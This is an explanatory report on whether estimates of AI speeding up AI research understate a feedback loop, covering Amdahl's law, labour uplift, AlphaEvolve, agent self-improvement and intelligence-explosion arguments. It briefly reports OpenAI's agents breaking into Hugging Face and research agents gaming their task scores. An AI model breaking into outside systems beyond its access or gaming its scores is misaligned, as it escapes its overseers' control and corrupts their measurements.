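# AI coding tools that help build their own successors, and whether estimates from earlier tools understate their effect

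## What a speedup estimate measures and in what sense it could be too low

A compiler, which translates a programmer's code into instructions a computer can run, stays much the same until people write a better version, and they have tended to do that slowly. An AI coding assistant, which writes, tests and repairs code on request, can change faster because it runs on a large language model, and the company behind it can swap in a better model within months. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a running record kept by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, lists six successive Claude models from the developer Anthropic between April 2025 and May 2026. Someone who kept the same assistant through those thirteen months could have worked with several different tools under one name.

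AI developers use AI coding tools in their own research, and increasingly to build the next generation of models, according to Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. This creates a feedback loop in which better models speed up the research that produces their successors. Most estimates of how much AI speeds up AI research come from observing past tools or models, so they may be too low if the loop is strong. Whether they are too low is hard to check, partly because people use "speedup" for several different quantities.

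### Task speedup, labour uplift and pace of progress

*Task speedup* is how many times faster someone finishes a given task with a tool than without it. *Labour uplift* is how many times as much research work the same staff get done with the tool, across all their tasks, including those it doesn't help with. *Pace of progress* is how fast AI capabilities improve compared with an earlier period. A large task speedup can coincide with a modest labour uplift and an even smaller change in the pace of progress.

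The gap between task speedup and labour uplift follows from Amdahl's law, which the computer architect Gene Amdahl put forward in 1967 in an argument about parallel processors. If a tool makes a share p of the work s times faster and leaves the rest alone, the whole becomes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

If a research project takes 100 hours, 40 of them spent coding, a tool that makes coding 5 times faster cuts those 40 hours to 8. The project then takes 68 hours, so research is 1.47 times faster. Even if coding took no time, the other 60 hours would remain, so faster coding can make research at most 1.67 times faster.

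By the same arithmetic, doubling the coding speedup from 5 to 10 only raises the overall research speedup from 1.47 to 1.56. If the coding speedup stays at 5 but the tool helps with 70% of the work, research goes 2.27 times as fast. This matters for the comparison with compilers, since a new model may take on kinds of work that the old one could not do. There is plenty of such work, because writing code is only part of AI research, which *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides into coming up with ideas, designing experiments, running them and analysing the results.

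Amdahl's law holds the mix of tasks fixed, though, and people change what they do when some of it becomes cheap. METR (2026) worked through the consequences in a note on task substitution. An engineer splits the day evenly between writing documents and writing pull requests (proposed changes to code), and AI helps only with the pull requests. Suppose the value of the day's work is the square root of the number of documents times the number of pull requests. The gain from AI then depends on which tasks one counts:

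| What one compares | Pull requests 2× faster | Pull requests 5× faster |
|---|---|---|
| Time to do the old mix of tasks | 1.33 | 1.67 |
| Value of a day's work | 1.41 | 2.24 |
| Time to do the new mix of tasks | 1.50 | 3.00 |

The top row is Amdahl's law. It understates the benefit because it ignores the engineer's shift towards work that AI has made faster. The bottom row overstates the benefit because it counts the time the engineer would have needed without AI for tasks that nobody would have bothered with then. METR calls the extreme cases "Cadillac tasks", which people take on only because AI has made them so much quicker. The middle row is labour uplift in the sense that matters for AI progress. It lies between the other two if people know how much AI helps with each task and divide their time sensibly, which is a fairly strong assumption.

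The difference between speed and value appears when researchers ask people about their own work. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. The median respondent reported working 3 times faster with AI, but put the gain in the value of the work at 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the wording of the question. These are self-reports from a convenience sample, and developers in an earlier METR experiment overestimated the effect of AI on their working time by about 40 percentage points, so the figures themselves deserve little trust. The gap between them is better evidence because the same people gave both answers.

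Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving a personal opinion that some colleagues reject, estimates how increased code output affects research progress. The calculation starts from Anthropic's report that its contributors merged 8 times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa assumes that researchers used to spend half their time coding. If coding and the rest of research had to be done in fixed proportions, as in the strictest reading of Amdahl's law, those researchers could at most have doubled their code output. The reported increase was far larger, so Kwa instead uses a Cobb-Douglas function, a standard economic formula that raises each input to a power reflecting its weight and multiplies the results. With a weight of one half on code, 8 times the code gives a labour uplift of √8, or about 2.83.

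Research also needs computing power, mostly for experiments, and AI help with coding doesn't supply more of it. Kwa borrows weights of 0.55 for labour and 0.45 for compute, so a labour uplift of 2.83 speeds up research by a factor of 2.83 to the power 0.55, or 1.77. The figures 8, 2.8 and 1.8 can therefore all describe the same company in the same quarter. The labour uplift could be too high, because AI may write wordier code than people do and some of the extra code may be barely useful. Kwa settles on about 2.5 for this reason. The estimate could also be too low, because it leaves out any help that AI gives with work other than coding.

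Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backwards to estimate how large the labour uplift must be if AI has doubled the pace of progress. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) prompted the estimate. Capabilities grow through both larger training runs and better algorithms, but AI researchers speed up only the algorithms. Algorithmic improvements would therefore have to arrive 2 to 3 times as fast for overall capabilities to advance twice as fast. If labour and experimental compute matter equally, the labour uplift has to be the square of that, between 4 and 9. Cotra raises the figure to perhaps 10, reasoning that faster research uses up the easy improvements sooner.

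Under Kwa's weights, doubling the pace of progress would take a labour uplift of only about 3.5. Most of the difference from Cotra's figure comes from Cotra's extra step for training runs. Both models are rough sketches, but they imply that progress need not have doubled just because surveyed researchers say AI has doubled their output, and that such a survey is no evidence that it has. They also imply that if AI did double the pace of progress, researchers would be getting several times as much done.

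### Time horizon and the Epoch Capabilities Index

Judging whether the pace has changed requires a measure of capability that works over several years. Most benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) do not last that long, because models soon score close to full marks on them. Two measures that avoid this problem come up repeatedly in the debate.

A model's *time horizon* is the length of task it completes half the time, where length is how long the task takes a skilled person. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. They timed professionals on software and research tasks, ran models on the same tasks, and found the length at which each model's fitted success rate crossed 50%. The tasks run from about a second to around 30 hours. AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* gives two examples. Picking out the file most likely to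 hold a password takes a person a few seconds, and repairing a neural network with scrambled internals takes an engineer roughly eight hours.

The *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI), from the research organisation Epoch AI, combines a model's results on many benchmarks (41 by Epoch AI's count) into one score. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) sets out the method, which estimates the difficulty of each benchmark and the ability of each model together, using models tested on several of the same benchmarks. The scale is arbitrary (Claude 3.5 Sonnet is set at 130 and GPT-5 at 150), so a single score means little, but a steeper rise in scores over time means faster progress.

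Both measure what models can do, and neither converts directly into task speedup or labour uplift. An eight-hour time horizon does not mean that a model can take over a professional's working day. The test tasks are tidy and self-contained, and the people whose times set the scale have about as much context as a new hire. Chan and colleagues also argue that it is unclear how far good benchmark results in general turn into productivity, because AI can be difficult to fit into real work.

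Time-horizon measurements are also imprecise. In a January 2026 note on their limits, METR (2026) put the usual error at about a factor of two in each direction. By May it was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable on the tasks it then used. With errors this large, a change in trend is hard to detect unless it is large or lasts a long time.

### How an estimate can be too low

An estimate could be too low because it is *based on an earlier kind of tool*. Compilers made programmers faster, as did machine learning frameworks, the software libraries that spare researchers from writing the low-level code for each neural network. Someone might expect coding assistants to speed up research about as much as those tools did. That would be an underestimate if the assistants differ in kind, for instance because they spread into parts of research that compilers never affected, or because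 they do more to improve their own successors.

A speedup estimate may also be too low because it is static, meaning that someone measured the speedup on an older AI model and kept using the figure. Respondents to METR's survey put the value gain from AI at 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026, so by their estimates, anyone still using the older figure a year later would have been about a third too low. Careful experiments are especially likely to produce static estimates, since recruiting people, running the trial and publishing the results can take longer than the gap between two models. But an out-of-date estimate doesn't prove there is a feedback loop, because the old figure would be just as wrong if models had improved only because companies bought more chips and hired more people.

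Finally, *a forecast that holds the speedup constant* could be too low. In March 2025, Kwa and colleagues found that AI time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. They extended that trend to project that AI would be able to do tasks that take people a month sometime between late 2028 and early 2031, but noted that the growth rate could change in either direction. Ho and colleagues made a similar linear projection from their capability scores and called it naive because it ignores what drives the trend. Such forecasts will be too low if AI's contribution to research grows, or too high if growth in compute slows and nothing makes up for it.

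A straight-line forecast holds the *pace of progress* constant. Holding the *labour uplift* from AI constant is a more pessimistic assumption if problems get harder as research advances. On Cotra's account, once AI has sped up progress, the uplift must keep growing just to sustain the faster pace, because the number of human researchers grows no faster than before. A forecaster who held the uplift at today's level would therefore be predicting a slowdown, perhaps without meaning to.

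Later sections test each of these possible errors against the evidence. There are three main positions on them. The first is that estimates from past tools and models are too low because each gain in AI ability speeds up the work that produces the next, so the acceleration compounds. The second is that earlier tools also helped build their successors, so the long-run trend already includes this kind of feedback and AI coding tools merely continue the trend. The third is that the feedback is real, but scarce compute and increasingly hard problems offset most or all of its effect.

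## How the work of an AI coding tool reaches the next model

Coding agents, AI coding tools that can work through many steps of a task on their own, now do some of the work at nearly every stage of AI research. How much this improves the next model depends on the kind of work. An agent that writes a better training algorithm improves the next model directly, but one that saves a researcher an hour of debugging helps only if the researcher uses that hour well.

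### The phases of AI research

Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) divides the work of an AI company's researchers into six phases (decide, design, build, run, analyse and communicate) and more than sixty tasks. Economists already have a similar list in O\*NET, a database of about 1,000 US jobs, but its tasks are far too broad to track the automation of AI research. Epoch AI also rates how far current AI automates each task, from 0 (AI adds nothing) to 5 (AI does the whole task with little or no human involvement), and acknowledges that the ratings are subjective. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) uses the same six phases to sort the output of the company's researchers' coding agents, measured in tokens, the fragments of words that a model reads and writes.

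People still make most of the decisions about what to work on, what to continue and where to put staff and computing power. High-level planning made up a minimal share of the agents' output at OpenAI as late as August 2026. That share is weak evidence, though, since a decision that redirects a month of work may take one sentence. Models have also become better at such decisions, according to BeInCrypto's *Anthropic Admits AI Is Learning to Build Better AI Faster Than Expected*. Anthropic showed its models research sessions up to the point where the researcher made a mistake. Its Mythos Preview model proposed a better next step than the researcher's 64% of the time, compared with 51% for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. Because the test used only sessions where the researcher had made a mistake, the result doesn't show that the model has better judgement than researchers in general.

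*Designing* covers research ideas and engineering specifications. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) write in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that Google reports using AI for both, to varying degrees. They add that AI systems are sometimes better than experts at predicting which ideas will work. At OpenAI, people still judge which ideas to pursue.

Agents have taken over the most work in *building*, which means writing code and preparing datasets. At Anthropic, the AI-written share of approved code rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. In January 2026, OpenAI was already using agents mainly for research and infrastructure code. People still steer much of this work. When agents at OpenAI successfully completed tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, over half of those tasks needed at least one human intervention.

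*Running* includes watching over training runs, test runs and the hardware they use, and fixing problems that come up. OpenAI's agents did notably more of this monitoring in August than in January, and gave researchers more technical help. People still decide whether to scale up a run or stop it.

The evidence on *analysing* results is patchier. Chan and colleagues note that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks, which experienced researchers can complete in hours or days. There is even less evidence on *communicating* findings, feedback and status reports, though one automated system generated an idea, ran the experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review for a workshop at a leading machine learning conference. Epoch AI points out that AI systems may not need to write each other summary memos as human researchers do, so some of this work could disappear before anyone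 automates it.

### What ends up in the model

A new model inherits some of this work directly. For example, a better optimizer, the algorithm that adjusts a model's internal numbers during training, lets the model reach the same ability with less computing power. Training data and training environments affect what the model learns. An environment is a set of tasks with an automatic check, and the model improves by attempting the tasks and learning from the attempts that pass. Recent progress in mathematics and coding has relied heavily on this method, according to Chan and colleagues. An agent that writes a useful new environment therefore helps to teach the next model. Faster training code doesn't change what the model learns, but it lets the company train the same model for less money or a larger one in the same time.

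Other work only frees researchers' time. Several OpenAI teams used to hold office hours where researchers could get help with broken experiments. Attendance fell during 2026, apparently because coding agents were good at troubleshooting, and one team stopped the sessions to spend the time improving its systems. The agents' debugging help could change a model only through what the researchers and support staff did with the time they saved.

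Extra experiments should turn up more improvements, so they can also lead to a better model, though less directly than a better optimizer does. Experiments per active experimenter at OpenAI reached a record in August 2026, but OpenAI's computing power also grew a great deal over the period, so agents may explain only part of the rise.

Some of the gain is lost along the way. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, represents the loss with a simple product:

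realised gain = χ × a

Here *a* is how much a more capable AI could raise later research productivity if nothing held it back, and χ, which lies between 0 and 1, is the fraction of that increase that remains after the development process. AI-written work is lost if it fails evaluation, can't be run safely, or never gets into a successor. χ does not measure how independently the AI works. A highly autonomous agent could have a low χ if most of its output fails testing, and χ could be high at a company where people are involved at many steps, if they check and integrate AI work efficiently. The share of code written by AI is therefore a poor guide to how strong the feedback loop is.

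### Faster training code

Google DeepMind's coding agent AlphaEvolve has helped train the models it runs on. According to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025), a fast Gemini model proposes many changes to a program, and a more powerful one proposes fewer but deeper changes. Automatic tests run and score each new version, and an evolutionary algorithm selects which versions the models work from next. The method needs a goal that a computer can score, and speed is easy to score.

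AlphaEvolve found a better way to split up large matrix multiplications, which make up much of the arithmetic in training a neural network. This made an important kernel, a low-level routine that runs on the chip, 23% faster and cut Gemini's total training time by 1%. By Amdahl's law, those two figures imply that the kernel took up only about a twentieth of the training time, so even an infinitely fast version would have saved only around 5%. In a three-month training run, 1% is less than a day, and halving the run would take 69 successive savings of that size.

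AlphaEvolve saved the engineers much more time than it saved in the training run. Optimising a kernel like this one had taken experts weeks, and AlphaEvolve reduced it to days of automated experiments. The engineers could use the time they saved for something else, but the direct benefit to the next Gemini was still only a 1% cut in training time. AlphaEvolve also improved how Google assigns jobs to machines in its data centres, which recovered an average of 0.7% of the company's computing power worldwide. Some of that may have gone to AI research.

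A year later, according to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), the company was regularly using the agent to help design its next AI chips. The agent had also found better rules for managing fast memory in two days, where similar work had taken people months. Chips are a slow route to a better model because manufacturing an improved design typically takes years.

Anthropic's models achieved much larger gains on a related test, in which the company gives each model the code for training a small AI model and asks it to make the code run faster. Claude Opus 4 averaged a 3-fold speedup in May 2025 and Mythos Preview a 52-fold one in April 2026, BeInCrypto reports, while a skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4-fold. These gains are probably so much larger than Gemini's 1% because AlphaEvolve improved one part of a system that expert engineers had already optimised, whereas Anthropic's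 models could speed up a whole program that evidently had a lot of room for improvement. The test shows that the models have become much better at this kind of work, but it is weak evidence of how much faster Anthropic can train its next model, since the company's own training code presumably has far less room for improvement.

### Better training methods

The NanoGPT speedrun, a public competition to train a small language model as fast as possible, covers a wider range of improvements. Competitors use eight H100 chips and must reduce the model's prediction error to a fixed level. They can write faster code or change the model and how it learns, and each new record includes the code that achieved it. In April 2026, METR used this history to compare the contributions of people and AI agents. Between May 2024 and March 2026, 36 contributors set 77 records in the small-model category, cutting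 the training time by a factor of 31, from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes.

Four of the 77 records are credited jointly to an AI agent and a human. A METR researcher graded the depth of every record with help from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. A *shallow* contribution might change a setting or upgrade a software library, while a *moderate* one takes some expertise to adapt an existing idea. A *deep* one is novel or far from obvious, and a *breakthrough* is new research that others widely adopt. These four records were all shallow or moderate, and all used or adapted existing ideas. But an agent called Station found a bug that people had overlooked for months, in which the compiled code ignored one of its settings.

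The agents' four records are too few to show that agents can make only easy improvements, and METR found that they were not particularly different from recent human records picked at random. Easy improvements can also have a large combined effect. Shallow and moderate records together made training about 21 times faster, while all the deeper ideas contributed a factor of only about 1.5. Switching to a newly released library alone sped up training by 30%.

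The count of four could also misrepresent how much AI contributed. It includes only records that the official history attributes to an agent, so it leaves out any set by competitors who used a coding assistant without crediting it. On the other hand, nobody outside the teams knows how much computing power the four agents used, how many of their attempts failed or how closely people directed them. The training data of the agents' underlying models may also have included relevant ideas. All four records date from late 2025 and early 2026, so they are evidence about older tools.

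A technique that works on a model this small may fail on a large one, but at least one idea from the competition has also worked on large models. The third record introduced Muon, a new optimizer that developers later used to train GLM-4.5 and Kimi K2, two models comparable in size to the leading ones. METR counts Muon among the human contributions. By its grading, no agent had produced anything that other researchers adopted as widely.

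### Agents that improve agents

An AI agent consists of a language model and a *harness*, the code around the model that controls what it reads, what it tries next and how it checks its results. Improving the harness can make the agent better at research without a new model. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents AIDE², a system from the company Weco AI that rewrites the harness of a research agent. The paper calls this recursive self-improvement, but in a narrow sense, because the models stay the same.

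AIDE² has two loops, one inside the other. In the inner loop, a research agent tries to improve programs for a range of AI research tasks, with a fixed budget for each task. In the outer loop, another agent rewrites the research agent's code. Each new version of the research agent receives a grade:

g(a) = (1/T) Σ r(x_t)

Here T is the number of tasks, x_t is the solution that agent *a* submits for task *t*, and r(x_t) is that solution's score on hidden data, so the grade is the agent's average score across tasks. The system keeps a rewrite only if its grade beats the best so far. Because the budget is fixed, a higher grade should reflect a better method and not just a larger budget.

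In eight days the system proposed 99 rewrites and kept seven. The best grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778, passing the 0.749 of an agent that Weco's staff had developed over two years. Two further runs kept only two and four rewrites. The changes were practical. For example, the final agent changed its approach when progress stalled, and it worked from a short summary of its earlier attempts instead of the full history. It matched or beat the human-built agent on four benchmarks that had played no part in the selection, including one on weather forecasting. On a separate set of tasks, the rate at which it gamed its scores fell from 55% to 32%.

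In the main run, however, the human-built agent did all the rewriting, and the improved research agent did not take over improving itself. Srikanth and colleagues tested that handover separately, in what they call an ignition test. They put an improved agent in charge of the outer loop and compared it with the human-built one over three runs of 50 steps each. The average final grades were 0.780 for the improved agent and 0.782 for the human-built one, and the results varied too much between runs to tell which was better.

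The feedback loop requires each improved agent to be better at producing the next improvement. AIDE² is good evidence that one AI agent can improve another's research ability and that the gains carry over to new tasks, but it does not show whether such gains compound.

### The wait for the next training run

Weco could use each accepted rewrite at once, because there was no model to train. Improvements to the training process have to wait until a new model is trained. Developers can use a new model in their own research almost as soon as it is ready, as Chan and colleagues note, but the training run that produces it can take three months or more. If an agent invents a better optimizer a week after a run has started, the company may have to finish that run, complete another and test the result before the optimizer leads to a better research tool.

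Burtsev works out how this delay limits the feedback loop. Suppose that a small gain in AI ability comes back R times as large after one full cycle, and that the cycle takes a time τ. If R is below 1, gains shrink from one cycle to the next, and shortening the cycle won't make them compound. If R is above 1 they do compound, but even with extremely fast research between training runs, their growth rate can only approach

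ln(R) / τ

A gain can grow at most R-fold per cycle. If R were 1.5 and a cycle took six months, the gain would take at least ten months to double. Cutting the cycle to three months would reduce that minimum to about five months. Faster coding helps growth reach the limit, but only a shorter cycle or a larger R can raise it.

A cycle includes more than training. In the summer of 2026, after its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It then placed extra security restrictions on Astra, its most advanced model. Over the following week, the computing power used for Astra-class training and experiments fell by 59%, and other models took up about 85% of the freed capacity.

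Companies can shorten the wait somewhat. They can keep improving an existing model through post-training, the further training that follows the main run, and they can use more efficient methods to bring a new model to a given level of ability sooner. It is unclear how far either approach can go. Companies can also start a new run before the last one ends, so that less time passes before an improvement can go into a new run, although the run itself takes just as long. The six Claude models that METR recorded between April 2025 and May 2026 came out less than three months apart on average. Anthropic could hardly have kept that pace by doing three-month runs one after another, so it probably used some mix of these methods.

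The public also sees new tools late because AI developers tend to use them internally first. When Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve, the agent's scheduling method had already been running in Google's data centres for more than a year. OpenAI was running training experiments on Astra-class models in July 2026, and The Rundown AI dates the announcement of GPT-6 Astra to 3 September. OpenAI's researchers would have had the chance to use Astra for their own coding before outsiders could test it, though the experiments don't prove that they did.

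An estimate based on public tools may therefore be too low for the developers, even if it is accurate for the tools tested. The delay also makes it harder to judge AI's contribution from recent progress, because a model released today reflects the help its developers had from earlier tools. Much of what current tools contribute will appear only in later models.

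## The case that estimates based on past tools are too low

The idea that machines could speed up their own improvement is much older than AI coding tools. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the mathematician I. J. Good imagined a machine that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so Good reasoned that such a machine "could design even better machines". He called the likely result an intelligence explosion. The argument assumes a machine that already surpasses people at all intellectual work, so it implies little about coding assistants that still need human help.

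Ajeya Cotra extended the argument to weaker systems in "AIs accelerating AI research", an essay written for the blog Planned Obsolescence when GPT-4 was a leading model. Cotra argued that AI systems could speed up research before they were superhuman. In popular accounts, people did all the research at a fairly predictable pace until they built a superhuman AI, which then took over and sharply accelerated progress. GPT-4 could not do AI research alone, but some researchers already gave it simple tasks, and one of them put off coding for six hours when ChatGPT went down. Cotra expected the next model to handle harder and more varied tasks, so researchers would give it more of their work. At that stage, Cotra wrote, "Using models gives a much bigger boost than it did the last time around." Anyone who had assumed that people would do all the research should therefore expect AI milestones sooner.

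By November 2026, METR had found that capabilities at Anthropic were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier, probably mostly because of AI, and Cotra had inferred from this a labour uplift of roughly 10. Cotra compares this to a time warp in which every researcher lives through ten days for each day outside. That is worth more than ten times the staff, because a team of ten doesn't get ten times as much done as one person. By default, Cotra expects the uplift to keep growing as models improve. Cotra writes in the post's subtitle that if the acceleration compounds, "the naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year". This extrapolation depends heavily on whether the acceleration does compound, and even a very large uplift today doesn't show how much the next model will add to it.

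Jack Clark of Anthropic describes the same "compounding effect" in Import AI's *Into the mist* (2026). As AI does more of the research, the returns to its work compound and the returns to human work diminish, so research gets faster while people do less of it.

### Faster work and new kinds of work

A new model can do its predecessor's tasks faster, and it can take over tasks that its predecessor could not do. By Amdahl's law, once AI is already fast at some tasks, making it faster still achieves much less than extending it to new ones. The table gives the speedup of research as a whole:

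| Share of the work that AI speeds up | Those tasks 5× faster | Those tasks 10× faster | Those tasks instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 1.47 | 1.56 | 1.67 |
| 70% | 2.27 | 2.70 | 3.33 |

The case for treating AI tools differently from compilers rests mainly on the growing share of the work that AI can help with. Extending that share from 40% to 70% doubles the maximum possible speedup, because the unassisted work falls from 60% to 30%. Better compilers might translate code more quickly or produce faster programs, but their use did not extend to other tasks, such as proposing experiments or working out why a training run had failed. Extrapolating from compilers therefore assumes a fixed share of the work and a low limit on the speedup. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that older technologies had feedback loops too, since better chips run better tools for designing chips. They suggest that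 AI may differ in how much it contributes to its successors. As it replaces people on more R&D tasks, each software improvement speeds up a larger part of the process.

Some evidence suggests that the share is growing. The benchmark CORE-Bench requires a model to reproduce the findings of published studies using the researchers' code and data. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, AI systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had saturated the benchmark fifteen months later. This work differs from writing a requested function, but it is still far from original research because the model starts with the original code and data.

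Anthropic's figures for its own staff's work are more direct evidence. According to Chan and colleagues, they show that the share of R&D work AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. Partly because of these figures, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030 (*The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, 2026). He had previously thought it was probably most of a decade away.

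The 26% can't be used directly in Amdahl's law, because AI also helps with the rest of the work, and some of what it now leads may be work that nobody would have done before. If the figure did describe the old workload, and AI's part took no human time, this work alone would make research at most 1.35 times faster, compared with 1.01 times in March, which is still a large change for five months.

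Much of the remaining work is choosing what to study, and AI might stay weak at that. Patel thinks this weakness would matter less in AI research than in mathematics. AI systems have solved hundreds of important mathematical problems, including a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours, but there is very little evidence that they can ask profound questions or open up new fields. Mathematicians want understanding as well as proofs, whereas AI companies mainly want methods that make training cheaper or models smarter, whether or not anyone can explain why they work. Persistence and a wide knowledge of existing ideas could therefore achieve a lot in AI research.

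Patel's example is the transformer, the design behind most large language models. The AI researcher Sholto Douglas argues that people could have invented it two years earlier, and many researchers already knew that attention, its central mechanism, was useful before the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer. The example is suggestive, but hindsight makes it much easier to see which known ideas were worth combining. Trying many combinations on large models also takes a lot of computing power.

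Amdahl's law may put the ceiling too low, because it assumes that extra output on one task can't make up for a shortage on another. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, relaxes that assumption. If AI can do a share α of research tasks, and the company has unlimited computing power to run it, research can become faster by at most a factor of

(1 / (1 − α))^(1 / (1 − σ))

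Here σ, which lies between 0 and 1, measures how easily one task can substitute for another. Setting σ to 0 gives Amdahl's ceiling. With σ at 0.61, the value in Tadepalli's calibration, the ceiling is 3.7 when AI can do 40% of the tasks and about 22 when it can do 70%. That is about a sixfold increase, compared with a doubling under Amdahl's law. No company has unlimited computing power, however, and the model leaves out the computing power that experiments need.

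### How a growing speedup changes a forecast

Suppose each of the next three model generations would take 12 months of research without AI. In one case, AI makes research 1.2 times faster throughout. In the other, the speedup starts at 1.2 and each new model multiplies it by 1.2.

| Model generation | Months at a constant speedup | Months at a compounding speedup |
|---|---|---|
| First | 10 (1.2×) | 10 (1.2×) |
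| Second | 10 (1.2×) | 8.3 (1.44×) |
| Third | 10 (1.2×) | 6.9 (1.73×) |
| All three | 30 | 25.3 |

A forecaster who measured the speedup during the first generation and assumed it would stay constant would expect the three generations to take 30 months. If the speedup compounds, they take about 25 months, an average speedup of 1.42. The forecast would then be almost five months too long, even though the measurement was correct when the forecaster made it.

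The example assumes that each generation is equally hard to reach. If each one needed 20% more research than the last, every generation would take 10 months despite the compounding speedup, and progress would not accelerate. The static estimate of AI's help would still be too low, because with a constant speedup of 1.2 the same three generations would have taken more than 36 months instead of 30.

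It also assumes that the speedup can keep growing, which by Amdahl's law depends on AI taking over new work. If AI only ever helped with 40% of the research, it would have to do that part 1.7 times as fast to give the first overall speedup of 1.2, and 4.2 times as fast to give 1.44. It could never give 1.73, because the overall speedup would stay below 1.67 however fast AI did its part. But if AI's share grew to 53%, doing that share five times as fast would be enough to reach 1.73.

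None of this proves that a particular estimate is too low, because it may have been too high to begin with. Suppose a survey had put the first generation's speedup at 1.44 when it was really 1.2. The resulting forecast of 25 months would be almost exactly right, because the respondents' exaggeration would cancel the later growth. Developers have overestimated their gains from AI before, so such errors are quite likely in estimates based on self-reports.

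### Faster progress and runaway progress

A speedup estimate can be too low without AI progress running away, since AI only has to help more than it did when someone made the estimate. Runaway progress is a much stronger claim. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) defines *self-sustaining acceleration* as a state in which AI systems are enough to accelerate progress without any growth in outside inputs such as human labour and training compute. It reserves *intelligence explosion* for capabilities that go to infinity in finite time. Chan and colleagues use *intelligence explosion* more loosely, for an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of advances into months or less.

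If the compounding in the example continued, the tenth generation would take less than two months and the twentieth about ten days, and an infinite number of generations would fit into 60 months. But suppose that 3 of the original 12 months are a training run that AI cannot shorten. The first three generations then take 28 months. A forecaster who kept applying a speedup of 1.2 to the other nine months would have expected 31.5, again underestimating AI's effect. But no generation can take less than three months, so new ones can never arrive more than four times as fast as they would without AI.

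The philosopher Toby Ord proves a more general version of this point in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Capabilities cannot go to infinity in finite time unless the time per generation falls towards zero, however quickly the improvements grow. Larger improvements could still make progress accelerate for a long time, because some kinds of growth are faster than exponential but never reach infinity. Ord calls all of this recursive self-improvement, including cases where AI only multiplies the speed of progress by some amount or where the gains soon fizzle out.

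Tadepalli works out when acceleration would sustain itself with a fixed number of researchers and fixed computing power. The answer depends on *capability*, the share of research tasks that AI can do, and *efficiency*, how much research it does per unit of computing power on the tasks it has already taken over. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people eventually hold research back. The company has to spread the same computing power over more and more tasks if only capability improves.

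Tadepalli estimates two numbers. The efficiency number is how many times the effective supply of AI labour doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. The capability number is how many times the ceiling imposed by the remaining human tasks doubles for the same increase in effort. The acceleration can last only if both numbers are above 1. Tadepalli estimates 1.07 for efficiency (95% interval 0.45 to 2.52) and 3.45 for capability (95% interval 0.60 to 8.22). The acceleration sustains itself in 49% of the simulations.

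Efficiency has the lower return in 80% of the simulations. When computing power is limited, a company needs cheaper AI labour as well as more capable AI. The simple version of Amdahl's law can make efficiency look less important than it is, because it assumes AI labour is free. But in the other half of the simulations, AI could still speed up research for several generations before the acceleration faded, and estimates from earlier models would be too low during that time.

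In *AI is already massively speeding up AI research*, the blogger Linch (2026) thinks reasonable extrapolations allow for superhuman AI as early as 2028 or 2029, even if the doubling at Anthropic is a one-time jump. If the speedup compounds, it might grow to 4 and then 8 times. Linch gives no calculation for those figures, and argues only that there is no strong reason to expect the speedup to stop. They would be hard to reach through extra labour alone, because under the weights for labour and compute that Kwa uses, research that is 2, 4 and 8 times as fast needs labour uplifts of about 3.5, 12 and 44.

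*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) compares forecasts that hold the present pace constant with others that add further speedup from automation. Experts disagree about how likely a dramatic acceleration is, according to *When AI Builds AI*, CSET's summary of a workshop on the subject. In *Updates from METR report* (2026), Tom Davidson of the research organisation Forethought sees METR's finding as strong evidence that AI will fully automate AI research sooner, but only moderate evidence that progress will then keep accelerating, which "could still go either way". Davidson expects full automation to make progress much faster even if the acceleration does not continue.

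### What would count against the position

Davidson breaks the feedback loop into three steps: better models add research labour, the extra labour increases total research effort, and the extra effort produces better models. Evidence against any step would weaken the argument for compounding, but it would not always weaken the argument that existing estimates are too low.

The strongest evidence against this position would be a labour uplift that stayed flat over several model generations, measured the same way each time. Estimates from older tools would then still be accurate, however much benchmark scores had improved. It would also count against the position if the share of work that AI can take over levelled off, even if AI kept getting faster at the work it already did. This could happen if AI improved mainly on tasks that can be checked automatically and people still had to make most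 of the decisions about which projects to pursue.

Labour uplift could also grow without changing the pace of progress. Chan and colleagues list the main reasons this might happen: diminishing returns to research, limits on compute and data, tasks that are hard to automate, and slow processes such as training runs. If uplift kept rising for several generations while the pace stayed on its old trend, older estimates of uplift would be too low, but forecasts based on that trend would not.

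If the pace did increase, the cause might be something other than AI, such as more hiring or more computing power for experiments. That would remove one piece of evidence for the loop. But Davidson points out that if those inputs had not sped up either, research effort must be producing more progress than people thought. This would strengthen the last step of the loop, so doubts about AI's part in a recent acceleration don't necessarily make future compounding less likely.

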